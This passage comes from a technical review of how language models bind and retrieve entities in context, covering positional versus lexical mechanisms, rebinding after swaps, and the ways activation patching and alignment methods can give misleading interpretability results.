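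The bell curve alone averages 0.76, well below the full formula, so the lexical and reflexive mechanisms explain much of the model's behaviour. The paper emphasises the contrast with the exact positional version, which averages 0.44, worse than giving every item equal probability. That comparison is less fair because the exact version puts all its probability on one item, so its score drops sharply whenever the model spreads its probability over several. The full formula scored between 0.92 and 0.95 on a second task and with Qwen2.5-7B.

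### Why short lists hid the mixture

Earlier experiments used lists of only two or three pairs, which have at most one pair in the middle. They therefore tested the positional mechanism mostly at the ends of a list, where it works best. They also mostly tested retrieval of the last item in a group, for which models make little use of the reflexive mechanism.

Short lists also leave too few possible answers to tell the mechanisms apart. The test with Ann and Tim needs four groups, because the three mechanisms and the original answer must each lead to a different item. With only two pairs, there is only one other item in the list that an intervention can change the answer to, whichever mechanism it affects. Careful design can partly overcome this. In Prakash and colleagues' stories, "beer" indicates position and "coffee" would have indicated Carla's name. But their result applies only to the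 first and last places in a list.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues found that the positional mechanism became steadily less effective in the middle of the list as they increased the number of groups from 3 to 20. Lists with more groups are also longer, so they padded the shorter lists with sentences such as "this is a known fact" until all had the same length. Padding changed the results little, so the number of groups matters more than the length of the text.

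Much longer padding, of 10,000 tokens, weakened the lexical mechanism and left little positional information for the first half of the list, apart from the first group. Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggest that this may help explain why models often miss information in the middle of long texts.

*The Geometry of Contextual Relations* (2026) also reports that models retrieve stated facts by their order of mention, using a subspace in which later facts lie close together. In Gur-Arieh and colleagues' lists, the middle groups lay close together instead, and the last group remained distinct.

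As in the lists of boxes, each food has the same rank as the person who loves it, so these results can't show whether the positional mechanism uses rank alone or an inherited rank.

### How positional encoding shifts the balance

All the models in Gur-Arieh and colleagues' study use rotary position embeddings in every layer. Some newer models vary them between layers. Command R7B and SmolLM3, for example, leave them out of some layers, while Gemma 3 rotates queries and keys at different rates in layers that attend to nearby text than in layers that attend to the whole text.

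In *Shifting Mechanisms*, Enouen and Galhotra (2026) applied the paired-list test to 22 models, nine of them hybrids of this kind. They tested 29 combinations of task and question, using lists of 20 groups. For each model, they divided the number of positional answers by the number of lexical and reflexive ones. This ratio was at least 0.59 for every model with ordinary rotary embeddings and at most 0.53 for every hybrid. It ranged from 1.85 for Qwen2.5-72B to 0.28 for the smallest Gemma 4 model.

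The two groups separate only when the tasks are pooled, and the gap is small. The ratio also leaves out answers that fit none of the mechanisms, which made up 7% to 43% of the total. If these answers cluster around the positional prediction, as Gur-Arieh and colleagues found, the ratio understates the role of position. In one Gemma 4 model, copying the activation had no effect in 40% of cases.

The 22 models also differ in size and training data, so Enouen and Galhotra compared three models with 665 million parameters that other researchers had trained in the same way. They gave each model a list of objects in 20 boxes and trained linear probes on the activation at each box's letter to identify either the box's place in the list or the object paired with it.

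| Design | Positional answers | Lexical answers | Ratio | Probe for place in list | Probe for paired object |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotary embeddings and full attention in every layer | 17.6% | 56.6% | 0.30 | 94.8% | 99.0% |
| Half the layers attend only to nearby text | 19.4% | 46.6% | 0.40 | 91.6% | 98.8% |
| The same, with no rotary embeddings in the full-attention layers | 10.0% | 68.6% | 0.14 | 82.7% | 99.4% |

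Limiting attention in half the layers did not reduce the use of position, but removing the rotary embeddings from the other half did. Removing them also made the order index harder to read, but the paired object remained easy to read. Enouen and Galhotra propose that the third design makes order indices harder to learn because the layers that receive explicit positions can attend to only 128 tokens at a time, and that the model would then come to rely more on words.

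This explanation fits the results, but the probe doesn't test it directly, and the order index was still readable 83% of the time in the third model. Enouen and Galhotra predict that a narrower attention window would strengthen the shift, but they did not have the models to test this. The comparison also covers only one task, and these small models favour the lexical mechanism on it whatever their design.

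The shift may have practical drawbacks and benefits. In another test, the researchers placed four numbers in a long text, each with a four-word label, and asked for one of them. When the labels had no words in common, the first design was right 97% of the time and the third 88%. When they shared two words, accuracy fell to 85% and 57%. This is expected, because a model that retrieves items by their words should have more trouble with similar labels. The third design did much better when the model had to return several numbers for the same label, with 81% against 35%. But the second design, which had not shifted towards the lexical mechanism, also fell to 75% with similar labels, so the mechanism can't be the only cause of the drop in accuracy.

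### Retrieval after the contents change

A model must also be able to retrieve the right item after a pairing changes. Suppose Box R contains a rabbit, Box S a sock and Box T a toy, and the next instruction is to swap the contents of R and S. The model could update the pairings immediately, so that R is paired with the sock before any question is asked. Or it could keep the original pairings and apply the swap only when it answers a question.

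Tang and colleagues found evidence that the model does not keep a complete, updated record of which box holds each object. They trained two sets of linear probes on the model's activations at the last token of the prompt. The first set identified which box each object was in, and the second identified whether each object was in the box being asked about. For objects mentioned in the text, the first set was right less than 30% of the time, compared with about 12% by chance, and the second was right nearly 90% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The model therefore seems to gather information about a box when the question mentions it, although linear probes could miss a complete record that is encoded nonlinearly.

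In *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking in large language models*, Oh and Demberg (June 2026) examined how a model handles a swap of two boxes' contents. They propose that after the swap, Box R and the rabbit keep binding ID 0 and Box S and the sock keep binding ID 1, and that when the question is about Box R, the model changes the ID it is looking for from 0 to 1 and retrieves the sock from the original description.

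Activation patching in Gemma-2-9B supported this. Information about the sock went directly from its original mention to the last token, while information about the boxes passed through the swap instruction. Copying the activation at the full stop after the instruction had a limited effect on the answers. This doesn't rule out an updated record, because the record could be spread over several tokens.

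Oh and Demberg then searched for the attention heads responsible. When they kept only 38 of the model's 672 heads and replaced the output of the rest with averages, the model still chose the right object 89% of the time, compared with 100% for the full model. With random sets of 38 heads, it was right 34% of the time, about the same as guessing among three objects.

One group of these heads seems to select the place from which the model retrieves the object. When the researchers copied only these heads' attention patterns from a text with the answer in the first statement, the score of "rabbit", the object in the original text's first statement, rose strongly. When they copied the patterns from a text with the answer in the same place but with different objects, the score of that text's answer hardly rose. So the attention patterns carried a location rather than the object itself.

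The researchers also tested whether these heads match binding IDs by applying mean interventions to the heads' queries, keys or both. If they do, changing both should cancel the effect of changing one, as in Feng and Steinhardt's experiments. The table shows how far attention moved towards the other pair, measured as the change in a log ratio.

| Model | Queries changed | Keys changed | Both changed | Random direction |
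|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 2.66 | 2.08 | −0.12 | −0.28 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.26 | 0.29 | −0.04 | −0.12 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −0.46 | 1.32 | 1.69 | −0.10 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.18 | 1.20 | 0.98 | 0.17 |

Only Gemma-2-9B gives strong evidence of matching. Gemma-3-12B shows the same pattern, but the effects are small. In the Llama models, changing the queries had almost none of the predicted effect, and changes to the queries and keys together did not cancel out. Oh and Demberg conclude that the Llama models carry the binding information mainly in the keys, but the intervention may have missed the relevant part of their queries.

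Oh and Demberg acknowledge other limits of the study. The main experiments use one swap, boxes named by letters and single-token objects. Other heads might take over if the identified ones failed, and the mean interventions would miss information that the model does not encode by addition. They did repeat the analysis of information flow with more boxes and an extra swap, and the results were consistent.

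Other changes work differently. Tang and colleagues found that when a text adds an object to a box, the model retrieves it through the same order subspace as the original contents. The tag for removal, which suppresses an object in every box, leads to errors in texts like these:

| Text | Object wrongly left out, CodeLlama-13B | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|
| The hat is in Box 3. Remove the hat from Box 0. What is in Box 3? | 84% | 49% |
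| Boxes 0 and 3 each contain a pill. Remove the pill from Box 0. What is in Box 3? | 56% | 27% |
| Remove the peach from Box 1. Put the peach in Box 0. What is in Box 0? | 62% | 1% |

Erasing the removal signal at the object's name in the best single layer restored the object in 59–74% of the failures on the first two kinds of text, but in only 24% of CodeLlama-13B's failures on the third kind. A correct answer on the third kind also requires the information that the peach went into Box 0 after the removal, which erasing the signal does not provide.

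## When an intervention gives a misleading answer

The evidence for binding IDs comes mostly from interventions, but changing an activation can produce the predicted answer through a part of the network that usually does nothing.

### A direction that only seems to carry a feature

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed how an intervention can give a misleading answer when a researcher patches one direction of an activation instead of the whole activation. Suppose one component of a network has two coordinates. The first is 1 when a question is about Alice and −1 when it is about Bob, but no later part of the network uses it. A nonzero value in the second would change the answer, but it is zero on every normal input. The component's activation is therefore (1, 0) for Alice and (−1, 0) for Bob, and it contributes nothing to either answer. The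 model gets the information about the person by another route.

Now suppose a researcher patches Bob's activation from Alice's along the diagonal, (1, 1)/√2. Alice's activation has the value 1/√2 in this direction and Bob's has −1/√2. To give Bob Alice's value, the patch adds the difference, √2, times the direction:

(−1, 0) + √2 · (1, 1)/√2 = (−1, 0) + (1, 1) = (0, 1).

The second coordinate is now 1, so the output changes. Patching from Bob's activation into Alice's gives (0, −1), which changes the output in the opposite direction. The diagonal therefore seems to carry the person's identity, although the coordinate that changed the output does not carry it.

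This happens because the patch measures a difference in the first coordinate and writes it into both. Patching either coordinate alone doesn't change the output, because the first is disconnected from the output and the second is dormant, with the same value in both runs. Replacing the whole activation, which turns (−1, 0) into (1, 0), doesn't change the output either.

### The same effect in GPT-2

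Makelov and colleagues found a real case of a misleading intervention in GPT-2 small. The task was to complete sentences like "When Mary and John went shopping, John gave a book to", where the answer is "Mary". The model does this partly by using information about whether the repeated name came first or second. They looked for a direction that carries this information using distributed alignment search (DAS), which adjusts a direction until patching along it changes the output as intended. They applied DAS to the residual stream after layer 8 and to the hidden activations of that layer's feed-forward network, which earlier work had found to contribute little to the task.

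The table shows how much each patch reduced the model's preference for the right name over the other one. A reduction of 100% removes the average preference, and a larger one reverses it.

| What they patched | Preference lost | Answers switched |
|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward network, whole activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| Feed-forward network, DAS direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The part of that direction that can affect the output | 13.5% | 0.2% |
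| Residual stream, whole activation | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Residual stream, DAS direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The part of that direction that the main attention heads for the task read | 127.5% | 63.1% |

The feed-forward network's hidden activations have 3,072 coordinates, but its output has only 768, so at least 2,304 independent directions in the hidden activations have no effect on the output. Removing the part of the DAS direction that lies in these directions should barely weaken the intervention if the model normally uses the rest, but here it removed most of the intervention's effect. In the residual stream, the same kind of removal made little difference.

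The test sentences had different names, objects, places and templates from those used to find the directions, so testing on held-out entities, a standard check against memorisation, does not detect this problem. When Makelov and colleagues replaced the feed-forward network's weights with random ones, they could find a direction with an even stronger effect. Finding such a direction is therefore poor evidence that the layer has learned anything about the names.

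### The reply from the developers of DAS

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They argue that normal activations often vary in directions that don't affect later layers, so a genuine representation can have a disconnected part. Ruling out directions because they have such a part may therefore exclude good explanations.

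Wu and colleagues' example is a toy network from Makelov and colleagues' paper. It turns a number x into the hidden values (x, 0, x), then outputs twice the second value plus the third, which is x again. The third value therefore carries the number to the output. But when Wu and colleagues removed the disconnected part of the third value's direction and patched the network's run on 1 from its run on 5, the output was 1.8 instead of 5, only 20% of the full effect.

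This figure depends on the length of the direction used in the patch. Wu and colleagues used the remaining part of the direction at its reduced length, while Makelov and colleagues define patching with directions of length one. At length one, the patch produces the hidden values (1, 1.6, 1.8) and an output of 5, so the genuine direction passes the test. The diagonal of the first two values, which Makelov and colleagues consider illusory, also passes. Both pass because this network's output depends on only one direction, and both candidates reduce to it once their disconnected parts are removed. The example is therefore too small to show whether the test works. The test is more informative in GPT-2, where the output depends on 768 directions, although a genuine direction could still fail it.

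Wu and colleagues also argue that switching only 4.2% of answers is a null result, which can hardly mislead anyone. They point out that lowering the probability of the right name from 0.505 to 0.5025 would count as a loss of about 50% on the other measure, even though the answer stays the same. Makelov and colleagues defend that measure by arguing that several components often contribute to one answer, so a consistent shift from a single component matters even if it is too small to switch the answer.

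The two groups largely agree on the measurements. When Wu and colleagues repeated the search, the directions they found switched about 70% of answers in the residual stream and 4% in the feed-forward network. The groups disagree about what the feed-forward result means. Makelov and colleagues concede that the layer might contain two real signals that normally cancel. In the two-coordinate example, patching along the other diagonal, (1, −1)/√2, gives (0, −1), which has exactly the opposite effect. Makelov and colleagues think such cancellation is probably uncommon, and their result with random weights supports this view. Wu and colleagues' position is more convincing as a claim about what the network could do than as a claim about what it normally does.

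Makelov and colleagues recommend searching in the residual stream, because everything that earlier layers pass on at a token goes through it. They also recommend checking the result using evidence beyond the model's final answers.

### What this means for binding vectors

Feng and Steinhardt's mean interventions avoid this problem. In the two-coordinate example, the mean difference between Alice's activations and Bob's is (1, 0) − (−1, 0) = (2, 0). Adding it to Bob's activation gives (1, 0), and the output correctly stays the same. The dormant coordinate has the same average in both groups, so it cancels when the means are subtracted. The intervention also adds a fixed vector, so it cannot measure a difference in one coordinate and write it into another.

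Directions found by optimisation carry more risk, but this depends on the method. The propositional probes described earlier used a subspace that Feng, Russell and Steinhardt calculated from derivatives of the model's answers. A derivative is zero in any direction that has no effect on the answer, so in the two-coordinate example this method would pick out (0, 1), without the disconnected coordinate. Swapping that component between two normal activations does nothing. Their successful swaps therefore suggest that normal activations do differ along the directions they found. They also trained a different subspace to make swaps succeed. This training doesn't exclude disconnected directions, so that subspace's failure with the third person could come from this kind of patching error as well as from overfitting.

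A mean difference includes everything that changes along with the tag, such as list order. Suppose a name's activation has one coordinate each for its tag, its rank in the list and whether a sentence comes before it. If the first name has (−1, 1, 0) and the second has (1, 2, 1), the mean difference is (2, 1, 1). Adding it to "Alice" changes all three coordinates, so the answer switches even if the model ignores the tag and matches names with countries by rank. Changing both the names and the countries also restores the original answer in that case, because their ranks match again.

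Unbalanced names can also affect the difference. If Alice comes first in 60% of the texts and Bob in the other 40%, the difference contains 0.2 × (Bob − Alice) as well as the change of tag. Testing on held-out names makes this less of a concern, because the leftover term contains nothing about the new names. Oh and Demberg took a similar precaution when searching for attention heads, scoring the chosen heads on 300 examples they had not used to select them.

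Testing on held-out names does not remove the confound with rank, because the new names still come first and second. To remove it, the researcher has to keep rank constant while changing the pairing. In the ticket texts described earlier, one could take the average activation at the first country when it belongs to Bob and subtract the average when it belongs to Alice. The country's own rank then cancels. The remaining difference could be an unordered label or the rank of the person, but either would link the country to the right person.

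### Activations that the model never produces

In the two-coordinate example, the network never produces the patched activation (0, 1) on its own. *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) calls such activations divergent and argues that they are common. For example, if normal activations fill a circle of radius 1 around the origin, taking the first coordinate from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which lies outside the circle. The paper proves that if the normal region is convex, some patch of this kind will leave it, unless the region is a box aligned with the coordinates.

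Grant and colleagues also repeated Feng and Steinhardt's mean interventions in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, using 100 texts. A successful intervention should make the activation at the first name look like one at a second name. They compared the shifted activations with real ones using the earth mover's distance, which is roughly how far one set of points has to move, on average, to match another. The shifted activations were further from the real ones than real activations were from each other. They say that this does not by itself make the original conclusions wrong.

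A small network from their paper shows how a mean difference can mislead. It has four inputs and three hidden units, each of which outputs zero unless its input is positive. The network outputs class A when the sum of the hidden units' outputs is above zero. The normal inputs are (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0) for class A, and (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1) for class B. The mean of the class A inputs minus the mean of the class B inputs is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5).

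| Input | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, first input | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| A, second input | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B, either input | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B, first input plus mean difference | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B, second input plus mean difference | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

Adding the mean difference switches both B inputs to A, but the first switches only because of unit 3, which is inactive on every normal input. Grant and colleagues call this a hidden pathway. Even a method that avoids the problem with the diagonal can therefore produce the right answer through a mechanism the network doesn't use on normal inputs.

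As one safeguard, they suggest moving the changed activation to the nearest normal point, counting points between normal activations as normal. In this example, that gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0) and a total of zero, so the switch disappears. But this point is the average of the two normal A inputs, and the network does not classify it as A. Points between normal activations can therefore be as unrepresentative as points outside them, which makes a failure after this correction hard to interpret.

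The best reply to this worry is that many divergences are harmless. If later layers do not use the unusual part of an activation, it cannot affect the answer. Grant and colleagues add that whether a divergence is harmful depends on the claim being made. An unusual value that does not affect the final answer could still mislead someone studying what one particular layer does.

Feng and Steinhardt's double exchange is still the most useful control for the claim that a model matches names and countries by their tags. It uses the same altered activations as the single exchanges, but the model returns to its original answers, which is hard to explain by the activations being unusual. The double exchange does not rule out a hidden pathway that itself compares the name with the country, since that pathway's effects could also cancel.

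Their other control, random vectors of equal size, is easier to pass. A harder version would use directions in which normal activations vary. For example, a researcher could split the names at random into two groups, subtract one group's average activation from the other's, and scale the result to the size of the binding vector.

Grant and colleagues propose training directions with a penalty on the distance between patched activations and the average of real activations with the same feature values. In a simulated task with ten classes, the earth mover's distance was 0.007 for directions trained only with this penalty and 0.032 for directions trained only on the network's answers. Both methods produced the intended answer more than 99% of the time, but the directions trained with the penalty worked better on classes left out of training. In a language model with 7 billion parameters, adding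 a small penalty reduced the distance without lowering accuracy. Grant and colleagues caution that a smaller distance reduces the risk of a hidden pathway but does not eliminate it.

### Maps that can fit any algorithm

A binding ID is a tag in a proposed algorithm that looks up a person's tag, finds the country with the same tag, and outputs that country's capital. To test whether a network follows such an algorithm, a researcher needs a map from the network's activations to the algorithm's variables. The researcher uses the map to find the tag, replaces it with another, converts the result back into an activation, and checks whether the network's answer matches the algorithm's. DAS restricts the map to rotations of the activation space, but the general definition of this test allows any reversible map.

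Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that allowing an unrestricted map makes the test meaningless. Such a map exists between any network and any algorithm under fairly weak assumptions, mainly that activations still distinguish all the inputs and that each possible output can be produced by some activation. In effect, the map can identify the input, run the algorithm itself, and output an activation that makes the network give the required answer.

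Their experiments show that this problem also arises in practice. On the task with Mary and John, they achieved 100% agreement between the proposed algorithm and language models with random weights. They also aligned the algorithm with the smallest Pythia models, which cannot do the task. A researcher using a sufficiently flexible map could likewise "find" binding IDs in a model that cannot bind.

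The obvious solution is to allow only simple maps. Feng and Steinhardt's interventions are about as simple as possible, because they add the same vector whatever the name or country is. Adding a fixed vector cannot compute which country belongs to which person, so this worry hardly applies to their results.

But restricting the map assumes that models encode information simply, which is not always true. In their survey of the linear representation hypothesis, Lee and colleagues list several counterexamples. GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B represent the days of the week in a circle. In GPT-J and OLMo 7B, researchers found a linear representation of the relation between countries and their capitals, but not of the relation between companies and their chief executives. The company-executive pairs occur together less often in text than the country-capital pairs. Lee and colleagues argue that a claim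 of linearity only makes sense for a particular model, layer, feature and dataset. If a linear intervention on binding fails, the model may still bind features in a way that the intervention does not affect.

Sutter and colleagues call this a dilemma because they see no principled way to decide how complex a map to allow in exchange for greater accuracy. They also found that as the Pythia models learned the task with Mary and John, simpler maps became sufficient for perfect agreement. A binding experiment could therefore fit the same family of maps to a trained model and to a copy with random weights. If both reach the same accuracy, the result reflects the map. If the trained model's accuracy is higher, it has probably learned something that makes the algorithm easier to find.

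Testing on held-out entities is also essential here, because a flexible map could memorise the answer for each name and country. But it is not enough, because a map that has learned the general pairing rule will also work for new names. The same problem arises when a probe does the binding itself.

### Answers that should stay the same

An intervention that changes the answer of interest may also change other answers. Grant and colleagues illustrate this by adding a context signal and an output for a third class, C, to their small network. At a strength of 0.8, the signal does not make the network output C on any normal input. But after the mean difference has activated unit 3, the same signal makes the network output C instead of A. A researcher who tested the intervention only without the signal would miss this. Researchers can't check every context, but they can easily include some unrelated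 questions. For example, after the tags of Alice and Bob are exchanged, the model should still answer correctly when asked for the capital of Japan and complete an ordinary sentence normally.

Oh and Demberg included a related control in their experiment with copied attention patterns. The score of the object at the copied location rose by 6.79, while that of an object that appeared only in the other text rose by 0.26.

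Asking about a second fact would test binding more closely. Suppose a text says that Alice lives in France and likes cheese, while Bob lives in Thailand and likes rice. If each person shares one tag with both of their attributes, the effect on the answers about Alice should depend on which tags are swapped.

| Tags exchanged | Where Alice lives | What Alice likes |
|---|---|---|
| none | France | cheese |
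| countries | Thailand | cheese |
| names | Thailand | rice |
| names and countries | France | rice |

The result in the last row is the hardest to produce by accident. Exchanging both sets of tags should restore Alice's country but leave her with Bob's food. Simply damaging the activations, or pushing the model towards whatever belongs to Bob, would not give this combination. Rank could still produce it if the foods come in the same order as the people, so the order of the countries and foods would have to vary independently of the order of the names.
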